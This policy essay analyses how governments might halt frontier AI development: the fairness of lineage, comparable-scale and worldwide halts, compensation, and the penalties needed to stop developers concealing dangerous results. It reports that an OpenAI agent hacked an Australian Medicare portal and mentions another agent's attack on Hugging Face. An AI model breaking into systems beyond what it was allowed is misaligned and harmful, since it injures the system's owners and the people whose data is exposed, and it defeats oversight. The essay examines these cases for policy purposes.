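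None of the training pauses lasted long enough to test what happens when a follower catches up. An 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of a three-month lead. A six-month pause would put the follower ahead, and the paused developer's customers and investors would have much more reason to leave.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Evaluators working inside the companies could help verify that pacing. If they had seen Anthropic's original schedule and could inspect its chip use until January, they could confirm the six-week delay without publishing trade secrets. Both companies have agreed to host such evaluators, but Zvi reports that the evaluators have not been given the full access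 of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The sample is also skewed, since it contains only companies that were willing to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want frontier AI to be developed more carefully, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares when they announced the summer pauses, so they had a reason to look responsible. A developer that thought the tests were wrong, or cared less about its reputation for safety, might hide a result or challenge an order to stop in court.

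## Who bears the cost of a halt, and whether that is fair

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to give up when they paused in 2026. If a government orders the halt, it decides who loses time and money, and those who lose will want to know why. A would complain that officials were punishing it for being first, or for testing its model more honestly than others did. B would complain that it had to stop because of something another developer did. C's government would complain that a worldwide halt would keep its country in second place.

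The complaints rest on different principles of fairness. One is responsibility, the idea that whoever creates a risk should bear the burden of dealing with it. Another is equal treatment, which means applying the same rule to everyone in the same situation. People also argue about whether a halt should leave everyone's rank unchanged. The table assumes a six-month halt and the earlier estimates of catch-up time, about three months for B and seven to 12 for C.

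| Halt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Stops and loses the lead to B | Continues and takes the lead | Continues and closes most of the gap with A |
| Comparable-scale | Stops and stays ahead of B | Stops because of A's test | Continues below the line and gains on both |
| Worldwide | Stops and stays first | Stops, still three months behind | Stops, still six months behind |

### The leader that stops alone

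A lineage halt is fair to A under the principle of responsibility. A built the dangerous model and hoped to profit from it, so A should pay for making it safe. Reaching the threshold first is a poor excuse, because A chose to race and benefited from leading.

A's complaint about honest testing is much stronger. In the earlier example, if the trigger was a broad ability that depends heavily on scale, A's crossing raised the chance that B had also crossed to 72 per cent. If B has crossed and its testers missed it because they did not look hard enough, a lineage halt treats two equally dangerous developers differently because one ran a better test. That violates equal treatment and discourages honest testing.

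While it lasts, A's halt also makes everyone safer, including those who give up nothing for it. B gets this protection and gains A's customers as well.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By 29 July, 1,224 people had signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the full text.

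Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all players would be better off if they all cooperated, but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whichever company or country will "move fastest and accept the most risk". Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* cites experts who said the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

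The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes one critic, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point about short pauses, since OpenAI and Anthropic both managed several in 2026, but his argument is weaker for a halt long enough to let a rival take the lead.

Restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But he also says that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in copying those practices once they heard why candidates had turned down their offers. Good recruits might make up for a six-week delay, but they are unlikely to make up for losing the lead.

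### The follower that stops for someone else's model

B can also argue that it isn't responsible, since nobody has shown that it created any danger. The best reply is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

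This argument is convincing when a company has had an incident of its own or trains its models in the same way as one that has. Otherwise it is less convincing, because rival models are more likely to share broad abilities than harmful behaviors.

Regulators can stop B as a precaution because its model is probably dangerous, even if B has done nothing wrong. B should then have a quick way to end the halt by passing a thorough test. A halt that kept B idle for six months regardless of its own results would be hard to defend on any principle except preserving A's lead over B.

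Smaller companies have a different complaint, that a freeze would favor whoever is ahead. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he predicts that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model "is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that rivals that cannot compete on quality have to sell themselves to the incumbent or close.

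These complaints are more about each party's position than about blame. A worldwide halt would justify them if it covered companies of that size. A comparable-scale halt would let Bellamy's institute keep training below the scale limit, though the institute could never use enough compute to overtake A by scale alone. A lineage halt would benefit the institute.

### Whether a halt protects incumbents

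Several critics think such rules are meant to protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let the current leaders spend less on training without worrying that more ambitious rivals would overtake them. It also argues that newcomers would struggle with the cost of complying, and that cooperation with China would restrain the makers of cheap open models such as DeepSeek.

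The article compares Amodei's proposals to a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric. Swope wanted the government to help companies with at least 50 employees form trade associations that would keep prices high. The comparison fits an agreement in which A and B set their own pace under an antitrust waiver, but it fits a government rule less well, especially one that exempts small firms. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies.

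Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal deal to slow development, according to NPR. They say the deal will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. A halt required by law could avoid the accusation of an illegal deal, but customers would still wait longer for better models.

Critics may be right that a halt would protect incumbents, even if they are wrong about the motives of the people proposing it. The Next Web calls the protection of incumbents "a charge, not a proven motive". In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,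 grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still does not want the industry to regulate itself, partly because Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

Whether a halt protects the leading developer depends on its scope. A lineage halt harms the leader and helps everyone behind it, so an incumbent seeking protection would have no reason to ask for one. A comparable-scale halt protects A from B and keeps newcomers from training larger models than A's. A worldwide halt protects A most, because it stops every rival that could catch up. A could also sell its best model for longer and save the cost of training a successor.

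### Uniform rules and judgements about each company

In August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four options for slowing American developers and suggests starting with the easiest.

The easiest kind of halt is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any remaining chips idle. Companies could still earn money from their existing models.

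Another option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might, for example, have to use 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. It would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for the computing and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive access would check how the company used its chips, and the company could not train on its customers' data.

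The government could instead limit which models companies use to automate AI research, for example by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group recommends either this limit or the minimum shares. Under the nine-month rule, A would lose much of the private advantage from its newest model, because customers would probably have the model before A could use it for research.

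The group's ideal is still the limit on risk described earlier. The outside assessors would have the same access as employees and would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and require the average to stay below a maximum.

Uniform compute rules tend to treat companies equally, so a government would struggle to turn them against one company. An official might still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but others could catch this fairly easily because the rule is clear. Bias would be much harder to prove if the decision depended on an assessor's judgement.

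However, reserving the same percentage of chips for customers costs some companies more than others. Suppose A has 100,000 chips and plenty of customers, while a new company has 10,000 chips and almost no customers. If both must reserve 70%, A might find a paying use for all 70,000 of its reserved chips, while the new company would have to leave up to 7,000 idle. A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting small companies or letting them donate unused computing time to safety researchers.

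The risk limit follows the principle of responsibility more closely than the compute rules, because it could make A withdraw a misbehaving model while B continued. The compute rules would slow both by the same proportion, and most of the delay would come early, when models were less dangerous, whereas a risk limit could slow companies most when the danger was greatest.

The drawback is that the assessors would have a great deal of discretion. Companies would press them to call their models safe, and a hostile government might press them to call a company's models unsafe. Sacks's attack on Anthropic shows that a company can have powerful enemies in the White House. Nolan also reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others, with few rules and little transparency.

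A government could limit the abuse by using a uniform compute rule for the first few weeks, when it knows little about the other models. It could then judge each company individually once assessors were in place, provided they published their reasons and the company could appeal. B would suffer briefly for A's test, and A would have some protection against an official with a grudge.

### Countries that are behind

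An American halt would not bind C, but it could still slow C down. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This is hardly unfair to C, since A does not owe its rivals anything to copy. The group's domestic plan would also let American companies speed up again if China was about to overtake them, so it preserves the American lead for as long as possible.

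A worldwide halt would bind C too, and Chinese critics already suspect American motives. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called pacing an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the slowdown, according to NPR. Each side has a case against the halt it is worried about, because China would gain ground if only American companies stopped but lose the chance to catch up if everyone did.

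C's complaint is stronger when the halt comes with other restrictions. Amodei wants Washington to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. If C stopped training and still could not buy chips, while A's country kept installing more, C would be even further behind when the halt ended.

According to the second half of the AI Futures Project's paper, international pacing would look much like the domestic version but could last for years or decades. The longer it lasts, the harder it is to justify keeping C six months behind. Uniform percentages would also favour the country with more chips. If American developers had ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, 5 per cent of the American total would still be ten times 5 per cent of the Chinese total.

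The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors and probably give them more access. They might make their AI research public, as in Plan A, though the group considers this less attractive for the United States to do alone. C has more to learn than A, so it would benefit more from open research, which could partly compensate it for stopping.

Equal treatment can mean that everyone stops on the same day or at the same capability. Stopping on the same day favours A. Stopping at the same capability lets C continue to the level A has already reached, which is fairer to C and would probably be easier for Beijing to accept, but it also creates another dangerous model. If the danger is loss of control, preventing that model matters more than C's right to catch up, and A's country should offer C something else, such as chips for approved uses or access to A's existing models.

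### Letting the halted developer keep selling

The simplest remedy for A is to let it keep selling its existing models, as the AI Futures Project's first option would allow. Those sales would replace some of the money A loses, and its customers would lose nothing.

Under a lineage halt, developer A would have about three months before its rival B could offer an equally good model, and after that A's sales would probably suffer. A may also have to withdraw the model that crossed the threshold and compete using an older one, particularly if the danger is the model's skill at cyberattacks.

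When the halt covers everyone, A's sales create the unfairness that Bellamy describes, because A has the best model and nobody can train a better one. The government could require A to offer rivals and smaller companies access to the model on the same terms as other customers, so that they could at least build products with it. A would still need to stop using customers' data and stockpiling material for its next training run, or the halt would only postpone its gains.

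### Compensation

Compensation could cover the financial loss, but it matters who receives it and who pays. B has a good claim if officials stop it as a precaution and later find that its model was harmless, because it lost money to protect the public and caused no danger. A has the same claim if its own test turns out to be a false alarm.

If A's model really is dangerous, paying A reverses the principle of responsibility and might even make crossing the trigger profitable. A fund could cover A's direct costs, such as wages for idle staff, but not lost profits. It should pay nothing to a company that skipped a required test or concealed a result.

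Taxpayers could reasonably object to supporting some of the world's most valuable companies, so frontier developers should pay into the fund themselves. Suppose A's halt cost $9 billion in direct expenses and developers split the bill in proportion to the compute in their latest runs. A would pay $5 billion and B $4 billion, so B would help pay for the safety it gained while A was stopped. But a levy based only on compute would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one, so companies with better safety records should pay less.

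### Sharing what the halted developer learns

A may spend six months working out how to show that its model is safe. If it has to publish the method, B could reach the trigger, apply the method and avoid stopping. This would be good for safety but very unfair to A, which would have lost its lead while developing the method.

Keeping the method secret would be worse, because B might then continue with weaker safeguards. It would be better to make B pay for part of the research. Requiring every company to publish safety work, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would also spread the burden, since A would receive B's findings in return. Some of the findings would also help companies build more capable models, and C could read them without publishing anything. Auditors would therefore have to decide which details A could withhold.

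Zvi agrees with the policy researcher Tim Fist that governments should avoid disadvantaging laboratories that take safety seriously. Making rivals pay for the safety research they use would be a practical way to do this.

### Stopping followers at the same level

A lineage halt is fairest to A when B must stop on reaching A's level. B can keep training until its own model is dangerous, but it can't overtake A. Something similar happened with finished models in 2026. Nolan reports that the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had capabilities similar to those that had led to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic.

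The treatment was still unequal, since Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. The difference may have been justified, but without published criteria neither company could tell whether the government had treated it fairly.

Even identical treatment would not preserve A's lead. If A stopped in January, B would reach the same level in about April. If both showed in July that they could continue safely, A would have stopped for six months and B for three, and they would resume at the same level. The government could restore A's lead by making B wait another three months, but its only reason for holding back a model that had passed its safety test would be to protect A's business. A should therefore have to accept losing its lead.

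A should not be the only developer whose models are tested properly. Testing every comparable model promptly would answer A's complaint about honest testing without penalizing B for A's model. Neither this testing nor a levy on B would help A against C, whose government would have to agree to the same tests.

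## Whether developers would avoid being the first detected

A developer is usually best placed to find out whether its model has crossed the danger threshold. A lineage halt gives that developer a commercial reason not to check thoroughly. Wider halts can tempt rivals to conceal a crossing and a leader to declare one falsely.

### What a developer gains by waiting

Suppose A suspects that its newest model is close to the trigger. Under a lineage halt, if A tests honestly today, it might have to stop while B keeps training and takes the lead about three months later. If A delays testing or reporting by three months, B may have reached the trigger too, in which case both will have to stop. If testers catch B first, A gains an advantage because only its closest rival has to stop. A therefore does better by testing late, testing weakly or reporting slowly. If B is also near the trigger, it has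 the same reasons to wait.

This matters even if A's executives are honest. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgement, and people under commercial pressure can usually find a reason to repeat a test when the result is inconvenient. The pressure is considerable because a developer that stopped would still have to pay for chips it could not train on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that run years ahead.

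However, if A's managers believe that their model could escape their control, they have reason to stop for their own safety. They are probably most tempted to conceal a danger when it falls mainly on other people, such as when customers might use the model for cyberattacks.

### How large the penalty has to be

This example uses invented numbers to show what a penalty for concealment would have to achieve. Suppose developer A loses 10 if it has to stop alone but only 3 if everyone stops, because then it keeps its lead. If A conceals that its model crossed the threshold, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody finds out. If so, A has to stop anyway and is also penalised.

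Reporting costs A its loss for certain. Concealing costs A the loss plus the penalty, but only if somebody finds out. Let L be the loss, P the penalty and q the chance of discovery. Reporting is at least as good for A as concealing if

L ≤ q × (L + P), or P ≥ L × (1 − q) / q.

When q is 0.3, the penalty has to be at least 2.33 times the loss, so at least 23.3 if A would stop alone and at least 7 if everyone would stop.

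| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if A stops alone | Penalty needed if everyone stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 27 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.75 |

If each unit is $1 billion, then under a lineage halt, a 30 per cent chance of discovery would require a fine of more than $23 billion. Courts might refuse to impose such a fine, and some developers could not pay it. Better detection is more practical, because raising the chance of discovery from 30 to 50 per cent more than halves the fine required.

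The calculation also has to include the chance that testers catch B. Suppose this chance is 50% if A's secret holds. Under a lineage halt, B's stop might be worth 4 to A, which raises the necessary penalty to 28. Under a worldwide halt, A would have to stop if testers caught B, so A gains less from concealment and a penalty of 3.5 is enough.

A large penalty can give a developer a reason to keep hiding a crossing. Once A has hidden one for a month, it will certainly pay if it confesses, but otherwise only if someone finds out. The penalty should therefore start small and grow with the delay, and a developer that comes forward before anyone discovers the crossing should pay much less than one that does not.

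Voluntary arrangements do badly on this measure. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties, as Gan points out. It doesn't order halts either, but if it did so without adding a penalty, a developer that cared only about its own losses would never report that its model had crossed the threshold.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

A developer that has not tested its model has no result to conceal. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed the same situation for ordinary products. In their model, each firm sells a product whose risk it does not know but can pay to discover. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers are wary of a silent firm, but they do not assume the worst, because it may never have run a test.

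When the law requires firms to disclose whatever they learn, a test is worth less to them because they cannot hide a bad result. Fewer firms test, and the public may end up knowing less. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty to disclose discourages.

The same thing could happen with a halt. Suppose there is a 45 per cent chance that A's model has crossed, as in the earlier example. If A runs an accurate test and must report the result, its expected loss under a lineage halt is 4.5. If A runs no test and somebody else would discover a crossing 30 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 1.35. Testing therefore raises A's expected loss by 3.15 under a lineage halt, compared with about 0.9 under a worldwide halt. A penalty for concealment does not change this, because a developer that has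 not tested has no result to conceal.

Making reports voluntary would not help, since A would then report only clean results and the halt would never begin. Regulators need to require the tests as well as the reports. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should make firms disclose everything they found, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. American rules, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A rule for AI could have similar gaps, so outside testers should be able to add tests when they suspect a danger the rule does not cover.

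Liability for carelessness, which Amodei favours, would not remove the problem. Polinsky and Shavell reach essentially the same result when firms are liable only for failing to take proper care. If firms must pay for all harm regardless of care, a disclosure duty makes no difference in their model, because customers know they will be compensated. That offers little reassurance if the harm is a catastrophe larger than any company could pay for.

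The model also assumes that each firm has a different product, so one firm's test result does not affect the others. Frontier developers' results are more closely linked. In the earlier example, A's crossing raised the chance that B had crossed too, from 45 to 72 per cent. B therefore has a stake in what A reports even if the halt binds only A.

### How hidden progress undermines restraint

How long a crossing goes undiscovered also affects whether rivals trust one another enough to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can change speed at any time, and no government intervenes.

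The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, each prefers to keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels, restraint depends on how long a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during that lag builds a lead that its rival never closes, even though the rival responds by racing too.

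The next table applies their formula to invented values. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 49 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 26 per cent. Safety advances at half the racing speed, and firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. The rate of disaster is zero while AI stays within the safe limit and constant beyond it.

| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe limit | Longest lag at which restraint can hold |
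|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | About 24 months |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

At a rate of 6 per cent, a firm that hid its progress for eight months would gain a lasting lead of four months, which is just small enough for restraint to hold. Real lags can be about half of eight months. For example, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so its rivals could not examine the finished model for about four months.

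The model has no tests and no regulator. It assumes that an undeployed AI system is harmless, while a real one could escape or speed up research inside the company. Openness makes restraint possible in the model but does not guarantee it, because when both firms are racing, neither would gain by slowing down alone, however short the lag is.

The firms maintain their restraint by threatening to race if either one breaks it. Governments may have no better threat against each other, since no court can fine C's government for hiding a crossing. In Gan's model of two countries, a government that discovers cheating in time resumes its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. The threat may discourage cheating, but a government that carries it out ends the halt.

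### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Important information can stay inside a company for weeks. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later.

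OpenAI sent the notice to an email address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia did not see it until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator took nine days to learn of the breach. Even after a developer reports a problem, the government can add further delay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem to discuss with their technical counterparts, TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports.

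That explanation is plausible. OpenAI reported the breach when it might have got away with saying nothing, which counts strongly against a deliberate cover-up. The government had not detected the breach itself, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began releasing Astra. There is no evidence that it delayed the notice for either reason, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the run or the release would not have known that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government system. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was checking its facts or stalling, because it could give the same explanation in either case.

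A deadline for preliminary reports would reduce this problem. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Kwon said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI was monitoring its tests in real time and had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, so a two-day deadline looks feasible for break-ins. A capability result may need more checking, but a developer could still report within two days that a test had raised a concern.

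Developers that report incidents promptly also help other developers. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar behaviour. TVN24 reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the hearing it had found no comparable break-ins to Australian government services. If OpenAI had hidden the attack, Anthropic would have had less reason to look.

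The Medicare case is only indirect evidence about a halt. It concerned an agent's actions rather than a test of a model's capabilities, and no law would have stopped OpenAI's training if the company had reported sooner. A developer facing a six-month halt would be much more tempted to spend another few weeks checking before reporting.

### Silence and false alarms under wide halts

A worldwide halt reduces what A itself loses by reporting, but it also gives B and C a reason to want A to keep quiet. In the example, each of them loses 3 if A reports. If the secret has a 70 per cent chance of holding, A's silence is worth up to 2.1 to each of them, or 4.2 together. If they passed all of that on to A, perhaps through a generous contract, the penalty needed would rise from 7 to 21, nearly as high as under a lineage halt.

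That is the extreme case. B and C would have to know about A's result, and an agreement to hide it would itself leave evidence. Government pressure may be a greater danger. A's government might prefer that A fix the model quietly rather than make an announcement that would stop the country's whole AI industry. An official can encourage delay by suggesting another round of checks, without offering a bribe.

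Under a lineage halt, B and C would want A to be caught, so they would have a reason to report signs that A is hiding something. If their vigilance raised the chance of discovery from 30 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed for A would fall from 23.3 to 10. That is less than half the penalty needed under a worldwide halt if B and C paid A to stay silent. Wide halts therefore encourage honesty only if regulators can keep rivals and governments from discouraging reports.

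A leader could also use a worldwide halt to protect its position. If B was about to overtake A, A might declare a crossing on weak evidence, accept a loss of 3 and stay first. A would have less to gain if the first halt were short and lapsed unless outside testers confirmed the result. A developer that knowingly made a false declaration should be penalized, but an honest mistake should carry no extra penalty, or developers would again be afraid to report.

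Followers may try to influence the verdict on A's model. Under a lineage halt, B would benefit from a low trigger or an unusually harsh reading of A's results, as long as its own model would still pass the same test. A worldwide halt removes most of that motive because B would have to stop too. But a follower that expected to fall further behind might still want one. C's government, for example, might welcome a halt just before A made a large advance.

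If all runs of comparable scale must halt, the developers behind A have different interests. B has to stop with A, so it would rather A stayed silent, or it might argue that A crossed the threshold because of a method that B does not use. C's run is below the compute cutoff for the halt, so C gains if testers find that A has crossed. A could falsely declare a crossing to hold back B, but C would then catch up faster. A would also benefit from understating the compute it used, because that would lower the cutoff and might stop C too. That figure is one of the easier claims to verify, because inspectors can check it against A's chips and running time.

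In the table, A's assumed loss under a comparable-scale halt is 5, because A stays ahead of B but loses ground to C. The penalties are based on a 30 per cent chance of discovery and exclude any payments from rivals.

| | Lineage halt | Comparable-scale halt | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss if it reports | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Penalty needed | 23.3 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Who wants A to stay silent | Nobody else | B | B and C |
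| Who wants A's crossing exposed | B and C | C | Usually nobody |
| What A gains from a false declaration | Nothing | Holds back B but not C | Holds back B and C |

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Placing outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei has urged, would probably raise the chance of discovery more than any other measure. If that chance rose to 80 per cent, a penalty of 2.5 would be enough even when A had to stop alone. Fudenberg and Koh also favour such evaluators, because revealing progress before deployment gives a firm less time to build a secret lead.

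Evaluators can do this only if they see test results when the company's staff do and can report them to a regulator without the company's permission. Somebody other than the company should also appoint and pay them, because evaluators who need the company's approval to keep their jobs share some of its executives' reasons to wait.

China and the United States would find it hard to accept each other's evaluators, but *Who Can Say No?* points to a precedent from 1987, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. The paper also proposes an easier first step, publishing a laboratory's governance arrangements without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. A laboratory would lose little by going first. But this disclosure would not show whether a model had crossed the danger threshold, so it can only be a step toward stronger checks.

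Employees can report some crossings that would otherwise go undetected. Suppose 20 people at A know about a concealed crossing, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 33 per cent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 64 per cent, and the penalty needed when A stops alone would fall from about 20 to 5.6.

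Real employees do not decide independently, and many own shares that would lose value in a halt. A lineage halt makes this worse because reporting a danger would hand their company's lead to a rival. Protection against dismissal and lawsuits may therefore not be enough, and employees might need a reward to offset the financial loss. Regulators would still have to verify each report before ordering a halt, since a mistaken or malicious employee could otherwise stop a harmless model.

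### Simultaneous tests and leniency

If outside testers examine every frontier developer at the same time, A cannot gain by waiting for B to go first, and A is less likely to stop alone. In the example where scale matters strongly, there is a 72 per cent chance that B has crossed if A has, so a test that catches 80 per cent of crossings would catch B about 58 per cent of the time. If A loses 5 when both stop and 10 when it stops alone, its expected loss falls to 7.1, and the penalty needed falls from 23.3 to 16.6.

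This helps less when the trigger is a propensity, because A's crossing then suggests little about B. Developers also finish their models at different times. If everyone knew the test date a year ahead, a developer could start its largest run just afterwards, so regulators should hold some rounds at short notice and test unfinished models too. A crossing between rounds could still go unnoticed, so evaluators inside the companies would still be necessary.

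Leniency directly reduces what a developer loses by reporting. Suppose a developer that reports promptly loses only 4, because a fund covers its direct costs and the regulator immediately tests its rivals, while a developer that hides a crossing still loses 10 if somebody finds out. Reporting then becomes the better choice once the penalty reaches 4 / 0.3 − 10, or about 3.3, instead of 23.3. Leniency should not let the developer keep training a dangerous model, however early it reports.

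Exempting the first developer to report from punishment for the concealment could also lead developers to report a crossing they have all kept quiet about. If A, B and C all know that A has crossed the threshold, each has to worry that another will report first. Competition authorities use the same approach against cartels. The exemption does less when only A knows about the crossing, because nobody else can report it.

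The relief must not be too generous. If A lost almost nothing by stopping and its report forced B to stop for months, A could again use a doubtful result to delay its rival. A should receive full relief only after outside testers have confirmed the crossing, or have found that A had good reason to suspect one.

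## Halts that start narrow and widen, with precedents from other fields

Regulators can decide the final scope of a halt after it begins. They could immediately stop the developer whose model crossed the threshold, hold similar runs for a few weeks while testers examine them, and stop more developers only if they find a reason to. Medical regulators did much the same in 2003 after one gene-therapy trial went wrong.

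### A halt in four steps

1. The developer that crossed the trigger stops all frontier training the same day. Anyone who is training a copy of its model or deliberately distilling it stops too.
2. Every run of comparable compute stops for 30 days, along with any developer whose finished model has a similar general capability score.
3. Testers examine those models. Developers whose models pass can resume, subject to frequent retests. Those whose models fail, or who refuse the tests, stay stopped.
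4. The halt widens to all frontier developers, in every country that will join, if models from several lineages cross or if the danger does not depend on whose model it is.

Thirty days is close to the 25 days OpenAI took in 2026 to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm conclusion.

OpenAI's framework already contains a version of step 1 of this design. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the company promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards of a matching standard. The paper also cites a bill that defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controls, which leaves out copies controlled by others.

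Most companies promise less than OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would pause development when their safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Meta clearly commits to stopping, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat. Once A's model has a dangerous skill, B could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable the threat, so wording like Meta's might exempt the followers that step 3 is meant to cover.

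Step 2 resembles the clause in MIRI's draft treaty, published on If Anyone Builds It, that lets an agency pause a whole class of training runs. Step 3 resembles *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a forum proposal that gives a regulator six months to evaluate each new size of model. If no model of that size passes, developers cannot move up to the next size until one does. The proposal applies to every new size, even if no test has found anything dangerous.

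Within one country, step 4 could use the power that Amodei wants regulators to have. According to Diario TI, that power would let them block a model's training, internal use and release. Across borders, the closest template is the 2024 outline of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Testers would also need some warning. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which covers a single government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a team must report and those that trigger a pause. If A had to report at a lower capability level, testers could be ready for B before A crossed the danger threshold.

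### Gene therapy after the French leukaemia cases

In 2002, doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris found a leukaemia-like illness in a boy they had treated for X-SCID, an inherited disease that leaves children without a working immune system. They had used a retrovirus, which inserts itself into a cell's chromosomes, to carry a healthy gene into his bone marrow stem cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked for the American trials most like the French one and put three on hold (NIH, *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee*, 2003). A hold stops a trial from enrolling new patients (BioWorld, 2003).

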